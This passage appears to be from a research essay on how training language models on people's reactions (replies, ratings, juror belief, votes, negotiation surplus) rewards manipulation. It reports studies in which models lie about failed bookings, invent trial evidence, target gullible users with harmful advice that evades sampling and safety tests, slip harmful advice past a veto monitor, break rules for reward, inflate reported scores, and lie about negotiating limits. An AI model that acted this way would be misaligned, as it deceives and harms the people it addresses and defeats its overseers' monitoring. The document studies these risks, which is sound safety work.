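An agent can also raise its score by changing who receives its messages. Suppose 1,000 people are on a mailing list. Half of them reply 8% of the time and the other half 2%, for an average of 5%. If an irritating email drives 300 of the less responsive half to unsubscribe, the reply rate among those who remain rises to 6.3%, even though replies fall from 50 to 44 and nobody has become more interested in the product.

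*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in systems that recommend articles. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by making its users more predictable. It might make them more predictable by driving some away or changing the interests of those who stay. Developers usually want it to get better at predicting, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

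Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner can still fail to *pursue* a revealed incentive because it lacks the ability or the data, or because another way to score highly is easier.

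Researchers can find out which incentives are present by drawing a causal diagram, an approach that Krueger and colleagues credit to Tom Everitt and others. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

$$\text{email} \rightarrow \text{recipient's belief} \rightarrow \text{reply} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

An agent can gain from controlling something only if its action affects that thing and that thing affects its reward. When the reward depends on a recipient's reaction, the recipient's belief meets this condition, so the agent has a possible reason to control it. AlphaProof's reward for a proof depends on whether the proof is valid, not on what anyone believes.

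Persuasion and manipulation look the same in the diagram, since an accurate email also works by changing what the recipient believes. But it wouldn't be sensible to reward an agent for leaving people's minds unchanged, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change people's preferences than add one to preserve them.

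Developers might try to hide the incentive by rewarding each email separately, so that the agent gains nothing from its effect on later ones. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which a learner plays against its own past choice. A learner that defects gets an extra half point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner rewarded only for the current round should always defect, and ordinary training produced learners that did.

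Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Many learners now gave up points in the current round to earn more later. The reward was the same, but learners that had made this trade earlier scored better and got copied. A company might do something similar without noticing if it ran 20 versions of its agent and kept those with the best reply rates each quarter. Versions that had driven away reluctant recipients would have misleadingly high reply rates.

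In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Some change was inevitable because showing users a topic increased their interest in it, so the researchers looked for extra change at the same level of accuracy. They found it only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. Weaker learners caused less change than ordinary training did. This supports the worry that stronger learners find strategies that weaker ones miss, though the users were simulated with only a few lines of code. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the changes each one made benefited another, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news service.

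### When honest emails would win instead

The selection argument depends on four conditions. The model must be able to manipulate people, manipulation must get better reactions, the reward must not account for the harm, and training must be strong enough for the difference in reward to change the model's behavior. Manipulation also earns reward more easily when the agent contacts each person only once or can tell who is susceptible. At each point, supporters of reaction rewards can reply that honest strategies may earn as much reward.

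In the reply-rate formula, training multiplies the existing share of misleading drafts, so a model that never writes misleading drafts would not start. But a very small share can be enough. If one draft in a million is misleading before training, the share rises to only about 0.015% at β = 0.002, but to 99.8% at β = 0.0005.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that training on tasks amplified rule-breaking that already worked for the original model. Some rule-breaking also appeared on tasks where the original model had shown none. But a model that breaks the rules 6% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of showing no violations in 48 attempts, so some of this behaviour may have predated the training.

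The model can also do the work honestly, and training strengthens that skill too. On one task, the model learned to do more genuine work whether or not it had permission to use certain resources, but its unauthorised use of them also rose sharply. On another, its reported score approached the maximum while its actual progress on repairs declined. A developer who sees real improvement can't conclude that the model has stayed honest.

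**Effect on the reaction.** Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict success, which is a reason to doubt that manipulation always brings more replies. Suppose the agent starts with 1% of excellent honest drafts that get 7% replies, as well as its 1% of misleading drafts. Strong optimisation (β = 0.002) then favours honesty, because the excellent drafts take over almost completely and the misleading share falls to 0.7%. Under weaker optimisation (β = 0.01), the misleading share grows to 2.5%.

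Critics can reply that this compares a good honest email with a mediocre misleading one, when the agent could also add a false claim to the good email. Honest emails are a subset of all possible emails, so the best email overall must get at least as many replies as the best honest one. The two get the same number only if no false claim, false impression or pressure would bring in more replies. That may be true for an expert buyer who checks everything, but it seems less likely for a busy stranger who reads the email for ten seconds.

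**Visible harm.** Penalising complaints helps honest emails, which rarely provoke any, but it also favours misleading emails that people don't recognise as misleading. Suppose a reply earns one point and a complaint loses ten. The original misleading email, with a 6% reply rate and one complaint per 500 emails, earns an average of 0.04 points. A subtler one, with a 5.5% reply rate and one complaint per 5,000 emails, earns 0.053, which still beats the honest email's 0.05.

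Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the general argument that if breaking a rule earns more reward than obeying it, even after expected penalties, training can teach an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle, and further training can make it better at evading the monitor. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that repeated training removes the violations that trainers notice and keeps rewarding the rest. It concedes that a bias towards simple behaviour would favour an agent that always complies, since it never has to work out whether anyone would notice a violation. But models already have some ability to tell when they are being tested, and training may make use of it. These are arguments about incentives and don't establish how often training favours subtler violations over compliance in practice.

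Weak training limits the spread of good emails as well as misleading ones. The coefficient β penalizes all drift from the starting model at the same rate, whether towards a clearer explanation of the product or towards a fake deadline. A developer who wants the large gains that Silver and Sutton expect from learning by experience will have to let the model drift far from where it started.

When a sender contacts the same people repeatedly, later replies to an honest email can make up for a misleading email's early lead, as repeat purchases did in the earlier $100 example. Few later replies are needed. If people who replied to the misleading email never reply again, the honest email catches up when it gets one later reply for every five people who first replied to it, since 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06. With a single cold email, there are no later replies to close the gap.

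Ngo similarly argued that an organisation that maximises short-term customer retention will lose customers in the long run. Christiano replied that long-run growth and profit are also easy to measure, and that firms are good at using short-term measures to pursue them.

**Targeting.** An agent that can tell who is susceptible may gain reward from manipulation that fails on average. Suppose one recipient in ten is susceptible and replies to misleading emails 10% of the time. The other nine reply to them 4% of the time, and everyone replies to honest emails 5% of the time. Sending everyone the misleading email gets a 4.6% reply rate, which is worse than honesty. Sending it only to susceptible people, and the honest email to everyone else, gets 5.5%. Even at β = 0.01, training would raise the misleading share of emails to susceptible people from 1% to 60%, while lowering it to about 0.4% for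 everyone else. Only about one email in sixteen would be misleading overall, so a supervisor who read a random sample would find it mostly honest. A test that compared the two emails across the whole list would find that the misleading one gets fewer replies, and would miss the gain from targeting.

The same ability could help the agent find companies that need the product and send them an accurate email, which might bring in more replies than any trick. But the agent can't give a susceptible person who doesn't need the product an honest reason to reply, and it earns the same point for that person's reply as for anyone else's.

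## What models learned when an audience's reaction was the reward

The examples so far assume that misleading emails get more replies, at least from some people. Several research groups have trained models on an audience's reactions to see what the models learn. Most used a simulated audience, partly because some of the tests would be unethical to run on real people.

### Customers, voters and followers

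In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion parameters each), to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters. One of the sample characters is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

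For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and each character chose the one it would buy from, vote for or like. The first training method taught the model to imitate the message most characters chose. The second also taught it to predict what the characters thought of both messages, which El and Zou hoped would help it learn what made a message work.

Training helped a little. The best result was for Qwen's social media posts, which the audience preferred to the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time after the second method, where 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before training and after the second method.

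| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

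Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest relative rise was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which El and Zou report as a 188.6% increase. About 49 of 1,024 posts were flagged, up from 17, a change too large to put down to chance. But Llama's rate on the same task fell, from about 80 posts to 57. The first training method also raised Qwen's rate and lowered Llama's.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. The standard deviations El and Zou give measure how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied over three passes, not how much chance affected which messages the model wrote. In the abstract of the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, El and Zou also pair that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9% gain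 in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

The categories are rough too. GPT-4o counted any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation. One trained model put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, at 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. That is a fabrication, but the test would miss a false claim with no number in it. Populist language meant charged phrases such as "take back", which need not mislead anyone. The sales test was broader and covered any pitch that would count as unfair or deceptive trading. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

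El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 100 messages, with ten positive and ten negative examples of each problem. It got 18 out of 20 right for four of the problems and 16 for unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten positive examples. But ten negative examples are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors alone could account for every misleading pitch it found from the untrained Qwen. A steady rate of false alarms would affect the trained and untrained models equally, however, so it wouldn't explain a rise after training.

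The simulated audience couldn't penalise fabrications because it saw only the two messages, not the product description or article behind them. El and Zou acknowledge that real people have outside knowledge and might penalise false claims. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source, but these didn't prevent the increases.

The results also depended on who was in the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education and income instead of a life story. Misrepresentation and populism again rose for both models under both methods, but seven of the other twelve rates fell.

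The training was mild by the standards of reinforcement learning. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented figure and the audience always prefers those drafts. About 4% of random pairs include at least one such draft, so a model that copied the winners exactly would invent figures about 4% of the time. A single round of choosing between two drafts can therefore at most double the rate of a rare behaviour. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, so luck or some side effect of the fine-tuning must have contributed too. Training that repeats the selection many times can increase a behaviour much more.

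### Inventing evidence for a juror

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors for 100 steps of GRPO, using the reward described earlier, which is mainly the rise in a simulated juror's belief in guilt. They used 1,121 cases for training and another 100 for testing, all from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor can tell whether the prosecutor made something up.

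A larger Qwen model played the juror. In one version the juror was neutral and began with a 50% belief in guilt. In the other it was stubborn, began at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. The juror's scepticism seems to have made fabrication worse. Against the stubborn juror, the untrained prosecutors made up about one claim per game, and the trained ones made up more than six. After training, almost every game against the stubborn juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of games when Qwen3-4B trained against the neutral one.

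In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor's instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present", but it told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed because the court records end in 1913.

Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror ended games with an average belief in guilt of about 96%. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the judge's belief averages 30% however the prosecutor designs the investigation, because a rational judge allows for the design. The juror had little reason to be so careful. It was told that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but also that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented note counted as much as a real one.

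The Qwen model that played the juror also audited the games afterwards. It could identify the fabrications as auditor because it had the list of evidence, which it didn't have as juror. People who receive sales emails often can't check the claims either, but they know that sellers sometimes lie, so the experiment probably overstates how well fabrication works on a wary audience.

The habit carried over to two settings the models hadn't trained on. In one, the model played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advising a patient on having more energy. Both models made up substantially more information than before training, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled. The nutrition setting had only 28 games, all built from the same five facts, but the house-selling setting had 211. A developer who trains an agent to win over one kind of audience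 should probably check how it behaves towards others.

### Which tactics paid

To find out which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games and had the auditor look for 42 persuasion strategies, of which they class 31 as acceptable. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some prompts produce better arguments, so a simple correlation between tactics and success could mislead. They therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and prompt, before calculating the correlation:

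$$r_k = \mathrm{Corr}(\tilde{x}_k, \tilde{y}).$$

Here ỹ is how far the juror's final belief was above or below the level predicted from the case and prompt, and x̃ is whether the prosecutor used strategy k, adjusted in the same way. If the juror usually finishes a certain case at 60% but reaches 80% in a game where the prosecutor misquotes a witness, that game counts as evidence that misquoting works.

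Distorting real evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe were the strategies that training increased most, and they were among those most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, as was anchoring, which means giving the juror a first piece of information by which to judge the rest. Honest tactics could therefore earn reward too. The correlations don't prove that any one tactic changed the juror's mind, since a prosecutor could use several in the same game.

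Some of the tactics may work only on a language model. One model trained as a prosecutor wrote that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". A model juror that has to output a probability might adopt that number, but a person seems less likely to. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues class time pressure and appeals to scarcity as acceptable, so their audit may miss some tactics that would count as manipulation under a broader definition.

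The audit has had only a limited check. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them, but they didn't judge the games from scratch. None of the 30 games came from the models that fabricated most. Half of the models in the check were untrained, and Wei and colleagues had trained the others with a penalty for unacceptable tactics, which reduced those tactics but limited the gains in persuasion. The auditor may still have counted fabrications correctly, especially obvious ones like the surveillance video.

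### Mistakes and lies

To find out whether the prosecutors were lying or mistaken, Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. They asked both in a plain question, with the case and the evidence in view, and mid-trial, just before the point where the prosecutor had made the claim.

The models accepted some of the fabrications as true, so at least part of the problem was error rather than deceit. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise than early ones, yet when the researchers gave the same set of claims to models from different stages of training, the later models made more mistakes. All the models did worse in the prosecutor's role than when answering the plain question.

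Anyone who tried to catch the problem by testing whether a model knows it is lying would miss the fabrications that the model takes for facts.

### Targeting 2% of users

In both experiments described so far, the model had little or no information about the person it was addressing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots information about each user. They trained the chatbots on simulated users' ratings in four settings, mainly using Llama-3-8B, which had already had safety training. According to their blog post of the same title, a language model rated thousands of conversations in each round from the user's point of view. The chatbot then learned from the best sixteenth as good examples and the worst sixteenth as bad ones.

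In the booking setting, a user asked for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, even when the tool's error message included an instruction not to give false information. In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to support a recovering addict's plan to take heroin before an important evening at work. In the other two settings, it encouraged risky choices, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant, and agreed with users' extreme political views.

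Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful answers to earn high ratings. Their experiment is therefore evidence of how easily models learn to give such answers, but it doesn't measure how often real users reward them. Models learned to give harmful answers within a few rounds of training, although the original model rarely did so in most of the settings.

In a later version of the therapy setting, only a minority of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot could read notes suggesting that each user was either gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and normally with everyone else. One user, Mateo, was losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the notes suggested he was independent, the chatbot praised his courage in admitting the harm he was doing. When they suggested he was gullible,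 it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife "needs to be more submissive".

The outreach agent in the earlier example uses the same strategy, sending misleading emails only to susceptible people, but here a model learned it from ratings. The strategy would be hard to notice. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find two gullible users on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

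The gullible users' share of the population made almost no difference to how badly the chatbot treated them. The blog post suggests that the absolute number of examples matters instead. If 2% of email recipients are susceptible, a company that sends 100,000 emails a day reaches 2,000 of them a day, while one that sends 200 a week reaches four a week, so large senders have the advantage here too.

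The notes made the task easier than it might be in practice. Williams and colleagues also tested subtler clues, such as small differences in the user's first message. The chatbot could still learn to treat the two groups differently, though in some tests it had a little more trouble telling them apart. Half the users in those tests were gullible, so the results don't show whether subtle clues would be enough to find gullible users when they make up only 2% of the total.

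### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour. It did improve the therapy chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had worked.

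The second safeguard was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of making them. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about subtitles, the chatbot agreed that they can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Such advice sounds reasonable, so GPT-4o-mini often let it through, but it hid the fact that the booking tool was broken.

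The veto failed differently in the therapy setting. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. According to the blog post, the chatbot seems to have extrapolated from the conversations that passed, in which slightly worse advice got slightly better ratings, and gone on to give even worse advice. If that is right, a developer who removes every harmful example still has to make sure that the remaining ones don't consistently reward small steps towards harm.

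Williams and colleagues also let the trained chatbots write out their reasoning in private before answering. This reasoning occasionally mentioned exploiting the user, but much more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine. The chatbot wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right" and recommended the drug. It seems to have lost some of its judgement as well as its honesty, like the prosecutors that had become worse at recognising false evidence.

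### From users to strangers

The simulated customers and jurors were third parties, but the people in Williams and colleagues' settings were the chatbot's own users. Some of the behaviors the chatbot learned would be more useful to an outreach agent than others.

Lying about things the other person can't see carries over most directly. The recipient of a sales email can't see how often the product fails or how many customers have cancelled, just as the user couldn't see that the booking had failed. The recipient also has less chance than a user to lower the rating later.

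Targeting also carries over, because a company often has notes on the people it contacts. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, since a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can use only tricks that work on raters in general. An agent that reads a recipient's job title, past purchases and earlier emails before it writes has much more information to use.

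Agreeing with people carries over less well to sales emails. The therapy chatbot earned good ratings by approving of what users already wanted to do, but most strangers who receive a sales email don't want anything from the sender. Some do, such as people with money troubles who want to believe in an investment.

### Training on real people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*, used real people's reactions to train a reward model. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The reward model learned from 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest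 predicted effect. The chatbots themselves were not trained on this reward.

For two open Llama models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Conversations in the study averaged 5.6 factual claims, so the drop in accuracy amounts to roughly one more inaccurate claim in every eight conversations. This effect is small, but it came only from choosing among drafts the model would have written anyway.

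By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion hardly changed. So selecting by people's reactions doesn't always make a model less truthful. The Llama models may have become more accurate because many of the conversations probably came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the smaller Llama.

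In the study, the most persuasive conversations contained more claims, and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate. With the settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a model made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones gave an extra advantage. The reward seems to have favoured making more claims, and accuracy fell as a side effect.

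This differs from the Old Bailey games, where inventing evidence was associated with success. The prosecutor there had a short list of evidence and a juror who believed every item, so invention was an easy way to strengthen a weak case. A chatbot discussing immigration or housing can draw on everything it has learned, so it can often find another true claim. If that explains the difference, a sales agent with a good product and plenty of accurate information would have less to gain from fabrication than one with few true selling points.

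The reward model did less for models that leading companies had already trained, adding 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Their drafts may have been too similar to give the reward model much to choose between. This small gain isn't strong evidence that large models would be safe under full training, because choosing among drafts can't teach a model anything new. The models in the three simulated experiments had at most 27 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. A larger model might find better honest arguments, but it might also find tricks that an automated auditor doesn't recognise.

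### Training on Reddit votes

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) trained models on a reward derived from Reddit votes. The reward model learned from about 360,000 comments to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as high as the comment it replied to. It was right 71% of the time on comments it hadn't seen. One comment it learned to reward was catchy and hard for a reader to check: "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning."

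Scott and Roberts then trained six models, of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to earn high predicted votes. They trained one version of each model on ordinary chat prompts and another on Reddit threads. After training on the chat prompts, all six did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. After training on Reddit threads, three did worse and three did better. Scott and Roberts conclude that factuality fell in every condition, which overstates their results. However, two of the models that improved ended with almost identical scores even though one is about 14 times the size of the other, which looks more like a fault than a gain in honesty.

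The models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only slightly, so the models don't seem to have simply forgotten what they knew. Truthfulness also fell in models that never trained on Reddit threads, so Scott and Roberts blame the votes themselves. That is plausible, because voters may prefer a popular misconception to an awkward correction. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on an unrelated reward, so some of the decline could come from the training method. Also, TruthfulQA measures mistakes, which aren't necessarily attempts to mislead anyone.

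Training on votes also improved some behavior. After training on ordinary prompts, five of the six models produced less toxic text and five became less sycophantic, although some of the changes were tiny. A second reward model, which was also given where and when each comment had appeared, predicted votes better. But Falcon-1B became more toxic and more sycophantic than the original model when trained on this reward. Developers therefore can't judge a reward based on reactions only by how accurately it predicts them.

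### Whether people notice false claims

El and Zou hoped that real people might punish fabrication. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to AI persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers prompted the models to persuade rather than training them to, so the results are better evidence about audiences than about the effects of training.

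The AI models changed opinions on political issues by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 payment to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Developers have since released stronger models.

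The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to a similar length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

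Participants mostly failed to notice when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, rewarding a model for people's reactions favors neither, so it gives the model no incentive to check its facts. If making more claims increases the reward, the model will then tend to make more false ones too, unless something else in its training discourages them.

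These participants were paid to take a survey and had little reason to look anything up. A buyer with money at stake might check more carefully, or find out later by using the product. The follow-up survey didn't test either possibility, but it found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A reward measured at the end of the conversation would have counted the full 12.9 points, although only about a seventh of that lasted.

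## What models learned when winning a negotiation was the reward

Suppose a customer answers the software company's email and the two start haggling over a yearly licence. The company would accept any price above $8,000, and the customer would pay up to $12,000. These limits are their reservation prices, and the $4,000 between them is the surplus a deal would create. At $11,000, the company gets $3,000 of the surplus and the customer gets $1,000. Each dollar added to the price moves a dollar of surplus from the customer to the company.

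Neither side knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to hide its own. If the customer admits to having $12,000, the company can ask for $11,900. Negotiators therefore withhold information, open with offers they don't expect the other side to accept, and sometimes say they can't go further when they can. Experienced negotiators expect this from each other, which makes it harder to tell when a trained model has started to manipulate people.

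### Why negotiators hide their limits

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side's limit is private and neither can be sure that a deal is worth making, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. A guarantee would require someone to force people to take part or an outsider to subsidise them.

For example, suppose a buyer's limit b and a seller's limit s are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both name a price at the same time, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. In the standard solution, each side's best response to the other is

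$$\text{ask} = \tfrac{2}{3}s + 25, \qquad \text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}b + 8.33.$$

A seller with a limit of $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer with a limit of $60 bids $48.33. They don't trade, although a deal would have created $20 of surplus. Under these rules, a deal happens only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible surplus. No other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average in this example.

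Rewarding a model for surplus therefore encourages it to conceal its limit. It can do this without saying anything false, because asking for $51.67 isn't claiming that the seller would refuse $50.

### Early negotiators

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who valued the items differently. The models first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised against another model and were rewarded for the value of the items they won. Some of them feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Nobody had programmed this tactic, but people bluff too, so the models may have picked it up from the human dialogues before the reward had any effect.

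The next well-known case was CICERO, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private agreements and then move at the same time. Reinforcement learning shaped how CICERO planned its moves. A language model trained on human players' messages then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games, CICERO scored more than twice the human average.

Meta described CICERO as largely honest and helpful to its partners. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception*, a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people. In one game, CICERO, playing as France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Meta designed CICERO's messages to match its current plan, so a broken promise could simply mean that the plan had changed. This one is hard to explain that way, because CICERO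 had arranged the attack before it made the promise.

### A buyer rewarded for surplus

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy products listed on Amazon. An untrained copy of the model played the seller. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|},$$

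where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. When a deal was possible, R was the buyer's share of the surplus. No deal earned 0, and a bid above the budget earned −1. Training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

A real company wouldn't know the seller's cost, but it could probably train a buyer in much the same way by using the amount saved as the reward. Dividing the rewards for attempts to buy the same product by the same surplus makes almost no difference, because GRPO already rescales them.

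Liu and colleagues describe four phases over 60 training steps, or about 31,000 negotiations. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open with much lower bids. By step 20, the bids were so low that sellers often walked away. The buyer then raised its opening bids slightly and closed more deals. From step 30, it lowered its opening bids again but still closed about 90% of possible deals.

On products it hadn't seen, the trained buyer captured 84% of the surplus in the deals it made, up from 24% before training. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, captured 44%. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's share fell to 41%, still more than twice the share of any other buyer in the test.

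Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to "advanced persuasion". As evidence, they cite longer conversations and the fact that the buyer kept closing deals despite lower opening bids. But where a deal was possible, conversations were longest at around step 20 and later settled at a shorter length. The buyer may have gained more from timing its offers better than from arguing better.

The researchers didn't measure honesty, but in one of their transcripts the trained buyer lied about its limit. The buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered the full $56 on its second turn and truthfully called that its maximum. After training, it opened at $10 and later said, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer," though it had just noted in its private reasoning that $35 was still within budget. The seller accepted $30, which gave the buyer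 79% of the surplus. The seller, which was untrained, had also bluffed by saying it couldn't go below $30.

Liu and colleagues also told some sellers to beg for a better price. The trained buyer still took 70% of the surplus in its deals with these sellers, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. The researchers count this as robustness, which makes sense if the seller is faking distress. But the reward would favour the same behaviour towards a seller who really was desperate.

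### Sellers with several buyers

The seller in *Learning to Sell* had a catalogue of similar products and several buyers, who could each buy only one. Its reward was the total surplus it captured. It had too few messages to bargain at length with every buyer, so it had to decide whom to talk to and what to offer.

The seller became better at matching buyers with products, even though the reward had no separate term for this. A better match can help both sides without any deception. If a buyer would pay $60 for one pair of headphones and $100 for another, and each costs the seller $40, selling the second pair creates $60 of surplus instead of $20.

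But the setup also gives the seller a chance to lie. Buyers can't see one another's conversations, so they can't check a claim that another buyer has offered more. The study measures rule-following, the seller's surplus and the quality of the matches, but not whether the seller's claims are true.

### A reward that favoured closing deals

Rewarding a model for its share of the surplus doesn't always make it a tougher negotiator. The Qwen models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* learned to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1. They could earn up to 1 point for their share of the surplus and up to 1.5 for using the software correctly and bargaining consistently.

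Imitation made the larger model a much more demanding seller. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%, though it kept more of the surplus when it did sell. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99%, but the model's share of the surplus fell to 40%, almost exactly its starting level.

The researchers regard this as a flaw in the reward, because a model earns no more for surplus by refusing a bad deal than by accepting a loss. After training, the smaller model accepted a loss in 6.5% of the negotiations where no good deal existed, up from 4% before, when it faced an opponent it hadn't trained with. But when a good deal was possible, the larger model did better by being soft. It reached a deal 99% of the time with a 40% share, so it captured about 40% of the available surplus on average. The demanding version captured at most about a third, because it lost so many deals.

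In the simulation, a model makes binding offers with one command and sends messages with another, so a program can calculate each side's surplus without interpreting the conversation. The simulation's records would make it fairly easy to check whether a seller who says "I can't go below $50" has a limit of $50, but the study doesn't report any measure of honesty. Its instructions recommended extreme opening offers and pressure tactics, so if models used them, the reward wasn't necessarily the cause.

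### When researchers measured honesty

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) did measure honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer or a seller. Its reward was its share of the surplus, with a small penalty for drift. Both sides named a price in each round, as in the $0 to $100 example, but they could also send messages. In the main tests, the trained side knew both limits and its untrained opponent knew only its own.

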